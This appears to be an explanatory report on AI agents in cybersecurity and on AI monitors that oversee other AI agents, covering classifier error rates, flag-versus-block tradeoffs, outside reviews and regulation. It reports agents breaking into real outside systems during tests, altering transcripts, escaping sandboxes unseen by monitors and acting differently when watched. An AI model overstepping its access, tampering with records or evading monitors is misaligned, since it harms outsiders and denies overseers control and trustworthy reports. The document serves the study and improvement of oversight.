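Incidents during testing have given organizations a newer reason for caution. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated took part. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the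 models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

These agents were carrying out attack exercises, so the incidents are only indirect evidence of how a defensive agent would behave. But a defensive agent may hold passwords and permissions that an attacker would have to steal, and if it misjudged where its employer's network ended, it could do a lot of harm, some of it to outsiders.

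Both episodes also suggest that telling an agent its limits isn't enough. Google runs its bug-finding agents on locked-down machines that can connect only to approved destinations. A security team could similarly give an agent permission to isolate laptops but no password for the company's main servers.

### Depending on one supplier

Agents can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to how well they work. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A team whose defenses depended on one of them would have lost it for 19 days.

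That is about 5 percent of a year, so the average loss of protection would be small. The timing makes the loss worse, because every customer loses the model on the same day and attackers can read about it in the news. A railway that owned its train stops in the 1920s didn't face this risk.

An organization can reduce its dependence on any one model by preparing a substitute. Google designed Chrome's bug-finding system to work with different models, including some whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it even if the supplier withdraws it. Staff also need to stay in practice. One respondent to Bromiley's survey described treating AI as a "digital intern" and warned that people who stopped using their own skills would be unable to cope when it failed.

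### Are organizations adopting too fast?

The 2026 surveys contain more signs that organizations adopt AI advice carelessly than that they refuse it. More people in Crowley's survey used AI outside any defined workflow than within one. Two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9 percent said this had happened more than 20 times.

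Those numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many recommendations the teams received. Advice with ten mistakes in 10,000 recommendations would be excellent, but it would be useless if there were only 20. Human analysts make mistakes too, and Robbins points out that five of them might handle the same alert in five different ways.

Many organizations can't make the comparison because they don't collect the figures. In Bromiley's survey, 45 percent tracked the time and money that AI saved, but only 25 percent tracked the share of real threats it caught, and 17 percent tracked its false alarm rate. Hospitals made a similar mistake with Epic's first sepsis model. A security team that measures only time saved could conclude that an agent is doing well because it closes alerts quickly, even if some of those alerts were real attacks.

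Some teams are better prepared. Forty-one percent of respondents ran AI analysis alongside their older systems, an arrangement that can serve as a trial in which the AI only raises alerts. A team that investigates where the AI and the older systems disagree can use the findings to decide which machines an agent may isolate by itself.

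## Will organizations let AI agents oversee other AI systems?

AI companies already use AI to oversee other AI systems. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn, who work on AI safety at Apollo Research, write that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main way developers oversee the agents they run internally. Developers adopted these monitors within a few years, much faster than railways adopted automatic brakes. Trusting the monitors too much is a greater risk than refusing to use them, because outside reviewers have found the monitoring weaker than it looked and AI models are getting harder to monitor.

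### What an AI monitor does

An AI monitor is a model that reads a record of what another AI agent is doing. The record may contain the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, and the reasoning many models write out while deciding what to do. Some monitors instead examine the numbers the agent's model computes internally on the way to an answer. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies among the things a monitor should detect.

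A monitor that finds something suspicious can flag it for a person (alert-only mode), or it can block the action or halt the agent (enforcing mode). Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate copies of a program's code. The agent finds some on the company's shared server and issues a command to delete them, though the engineer may have meant only the copies on one laptop. In alert-only mode, someone finds out after the branches are gone, whereas a monitor in enforcing mode can block the command first, so the agent has to ask which branches the engineer meant.

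### Flagging and blocking

Flagging doesn't slow the agent down, but people can respond too late. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing its behavior three minutes later, but nobody stopped it for about another two and a half hours. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites the case as an example of how quickly developers can notice a problem, but it also shows that they can be slow to act. An agent that takes an action every five seconds would take 1,800 actions in two and a half hours.

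OpenAI has since shortened the technical part of that delay. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though 35 seconds is enough time for seven such actions. Most of the remaining delay is the time people take to decide.

After the July 2026 break-ins, OpenAI also limited that time. TechSpot reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and that staff must pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the alert as false within 30 minutes. This rule resembles the device on the Quebec North Shore and Labrador Railway, which brakes the train if the crew doesn't respond. It has the same weakness, since a person who wrongly dismisses an alert lets the agent carry on.

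Developers can also search old records for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins by its models. The scan missed a fourth, from January, which the company found only in August while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that were flagged, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At five minutes each, one person would need about 380 working years to review them. The wider search found no further cases as serious.

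| | Flagging after the act | Blocking before the act |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the agent's work | None | A short wait for each action checked |
| Time before someone stops the harm | Minutes to months | None, if the monitor catches it |
| Running cost | High if the monitor reads everything | Lower if it checks only risky actions |
| Effect of an unneeded intervention | Wastes a reviewer's time | The agent tries another way or waits for a person |

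### A classifier replaces the permission prompt

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on blocking. Its coding tool, Claude Code, originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At some point, 62 percent of users had either bypassed the checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

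Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To test whether users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research company for a coding study and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

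People caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, a small gain given how often people would be interrupted. But the testers were in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so programmers at work may well be more careful. Anthropic also sells the tool and benefits if customers let it run for longer. The effect of repetition is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

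Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit those in the current project without review by the classifier, because these actions change nothing or are easy to reverse. The classifier runs riskier actions through a fast yes-or-no filter, then runs any that the filter flags through a slower check that reasons about the case. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

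Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevents most of the unneeded blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

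Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be right. That error rate would be intolerable if each mistake stopped a train. Because the agent usually finds another way to do its task within moments, d in the cost model is so small that enforcing mode can be worthwhile even when most blocks are mistaken.

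Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. It planned to do the same for large companies after their administrators had time to review the change. Users can switch back. Like Microsoft with its security software, Anthropic used a default to move many customers to enforcing mode at once, but most of these customers had already been approving nearly everything.

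Data from real use also favors the classifier, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Another model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

### Monitors inside the developers

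Developers give their own agents far more computing power and access than most customers do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers an assessment, early that year, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

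Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from blocking, and the company uses both. By default, its staff run Claude Code in auto mode, whose classifier once stopped an agent from shutting down about 2,000 groups of running programs and deleting training jobs using hundreds of processors. OpenAI combines automated investigators that examine a model's reasoning and tool use with classifiers that read its internal activity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

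Monitors that read a model's internal activity could matter more as its written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now prioritizes this kind of use. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text. The team says these monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Organizations therefore have good reason to run them in alert-only mode alongside other monitors, where a mistake does little harm and staff can learn how often they are right.

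### What outside reviewers found

The strongest public criticism of a developer's monitoring came from METR in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

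Jurkovic and colleagues based this relatively light review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change, which makes their criticism more credible.

The UK institute's evidence is about the models being monitored. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before their release and reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

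One of those properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has little to check if the model can do the work without writing it down.

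The institute also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent overall. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The results therefore don't show how often any developer's real monitoring fails, but the change from earlier models is worrying. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors as a core approach to oversight.

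Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer at the same time. The two trends can partly cancel out. If an agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10 percent of cases, misbehavior goes unseen in one task in 10,000. If a newer agent misbehaves half as often but the monitor misses 30 percent of cases, the rate of unseen misbehavior rises by 50 percent.

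### What carries over from the four histories

As on the railways, the company that pays for protection gets only part of the benefit. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covers. Much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people, as it did when agents broke into outside companies in 2026. A developer that monitors carefully can also fall behind one that doesn't, much as an exchange that halts trading on its own loses business to competitors. So although developers have installed monitors quickly so far, voluntary adoption may weaken when competition is fiercest.

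Human approval also becomes routine. British drivers canceled the warning horn out of habit, and habit is probably also why the testers approved dangerous commands after 50 requests.

The Southall accident has a partial parallel in AI monitoring. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI wrote in its report on the July break-ins that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. OpenAI was describing a later system, whereas the protection at Southall was already on the train, but in both cases the gap in coverage mattered more than the quality of the equipment. Apollo sensibly proposes to start testing monitors by checking whether they cover every place where a developer runs agents.

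### Where the histories stop helping

An AI monitor built from the same model as the agent might misjudge a situation in the same way, whereas an automatic brake doesn't get distracted when the driver does. Suppose again that the agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10 percent of ordinary cases. If half of the misbehavior comes from a blind spot the two models share, the monitor misses all of that half and 10 percent of the rest, so undetected cases rise from one task in 10,000 to about one in 1,800. Using a different company's model, or a monitor that ignores the agent's explanations, should reduce the overlap in blind spots, but nobody can assume it is zero.

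The system under oversight can also change in response, just as traders may rush to sell before a halt and attackers try to fool security tools. Unlike trains, AI systems can also get better at evading controls every few months. Henry writes that METR found agents involved in the July break-ins had altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and that it couldn't rule out better attempts it had missed. Investigators therefore have to treat an agent's own records as possibly unreliable, which crash investigators seldom have to do with a train's data recorder.

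AI agents also have no long accident record. American investigators could draw on 50 years of preventable rail accidents, while most of the known incidents with AI agents happened in 2026. If METR is right that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that the monitors work, since weak models would not have caused one even with poor monitors.

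Finally, the monitors' errors are hard to predict. An engineer can calculate from a train's speed and brakes when Britain's cheaper protection system will stop it too late, but nobody can do the same for a classifier, so developers have to rely on tests. According to 凤凰网科技, the UK institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, which makes good test results less reassuring.

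Despite these differences, developers should still let monitors act first where mistakes are easy to reverse, check that the monitors are running, and count unneeded interventions as well as missed dangers. The lesson about trials has to change, because each new model changes the conditions and developers have to repeat the trial.

### Laws and voluntary deadlines

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. These requirements were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for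 most of these uses, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a company could comply by having an AI monitor check each step while trained staff keep the power to stop the system. Such a rule helps automated oversight, because a monitor is much more useful when somebody has the authority and means to act on its alerts. But a company that wants a simple way to show compliance may add an approval button instead. If staff click it as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the button will delay work and provide very little protection, and the company may also feel less need for a working monitor.

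Most agents that write code inside AI companies probably fall outside Article 14, because that work isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The Act places other duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models the Act covers, and its separate Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires.

The United States relies mainly on a voluntary agreement for AI oversight, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

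Companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. Compliance will also be harder to verify than it was with the federal email order, because checking whether a safety team can halt a valuable training run is much harder than checking whether the team exists. The January standards could partly solve this problem if they require companies to measure how many dangers their monitors miss and how quickly staff respond. A voluntary agreement also gives the government less power over a company that misses a deadline.

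### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo and two other organizations. The organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

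Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close socially to the AI companies to be an independent check, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, since bank supervisors have legal authority. METR is more like the American and Canadian rail safety boards, which could only investigate and recommend, and which railways and regulators ignored for decades.

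Even so, those boards gave the public a record that the railways had no interest in compiling, and evaluators can do the same for AI. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing transcripts for METR. Evaluators can also show where the public evidence is incomplete. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

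### The case for keeping people in charge

Humans can stay in charge of AI agents without approving every command. Anthropic's data shows that people review commands badly when they are interrupted dozens of times a day. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they still suggest that people pay attention when a decision is worth their time. A company could therefore ask for approval less often and about more important decisions.

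People also know what they want. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A better model may guess the user's wishes more accurately, but the user can state them directly. Anthropic says the classifier can't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

Copies of one AI monitor may all miss the same problem at the same time, whereas human reviewers are more likely to miss different ones. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed so many computers because they all received the same file. A shared flaw in AI monitors could be worse, because the computers would appear to be working normally.

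*Suspicious Minds*, a 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If an AI agent harms someone through an action that an AI monitor approved, the victim needs to know whose decision led to it. In the British Post Office prosecutions, too few people in authority were willing to question the software.

Handing over control may also be hard to reverse, because staff lose skills they no longer use. By the time the monitors prove unreliable, there may be nobody left who can take over. The UK institute's findings strengthen this argument, because developers are coming to depend on monitors as models become harder to monitor.

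These arguments justify keeping people in charge of the rules, the irreversible decisions and the power to stop, but they don't justify making people read everything, which they cannot do. Vorwerck (2026) notes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when agents work for hours or many run in parallel. Many users respond by bypassing the checks, as they did from the start in a quarter of Claude Code sessions. A rule that requires more attention than people have will often lead to no oversight at all.

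Organizations also give up much less power to an AI monitor that can only stop work than to an agent that can act. If the monitor halts an agent by mistake, a person can restart the work, usually with only some lost time. Developers could let monitors halt agents without permission but require a person to approve the restart, ideally someone who isn't under pressure to finish the task. This wouldn't help with dangers the monitor misses, so people would still need to check a sample of the actions it allowed.

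Stopping an agent can sometimes cause harm. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave them unusable, so the developer would need to build in points where the agent can stop safely.
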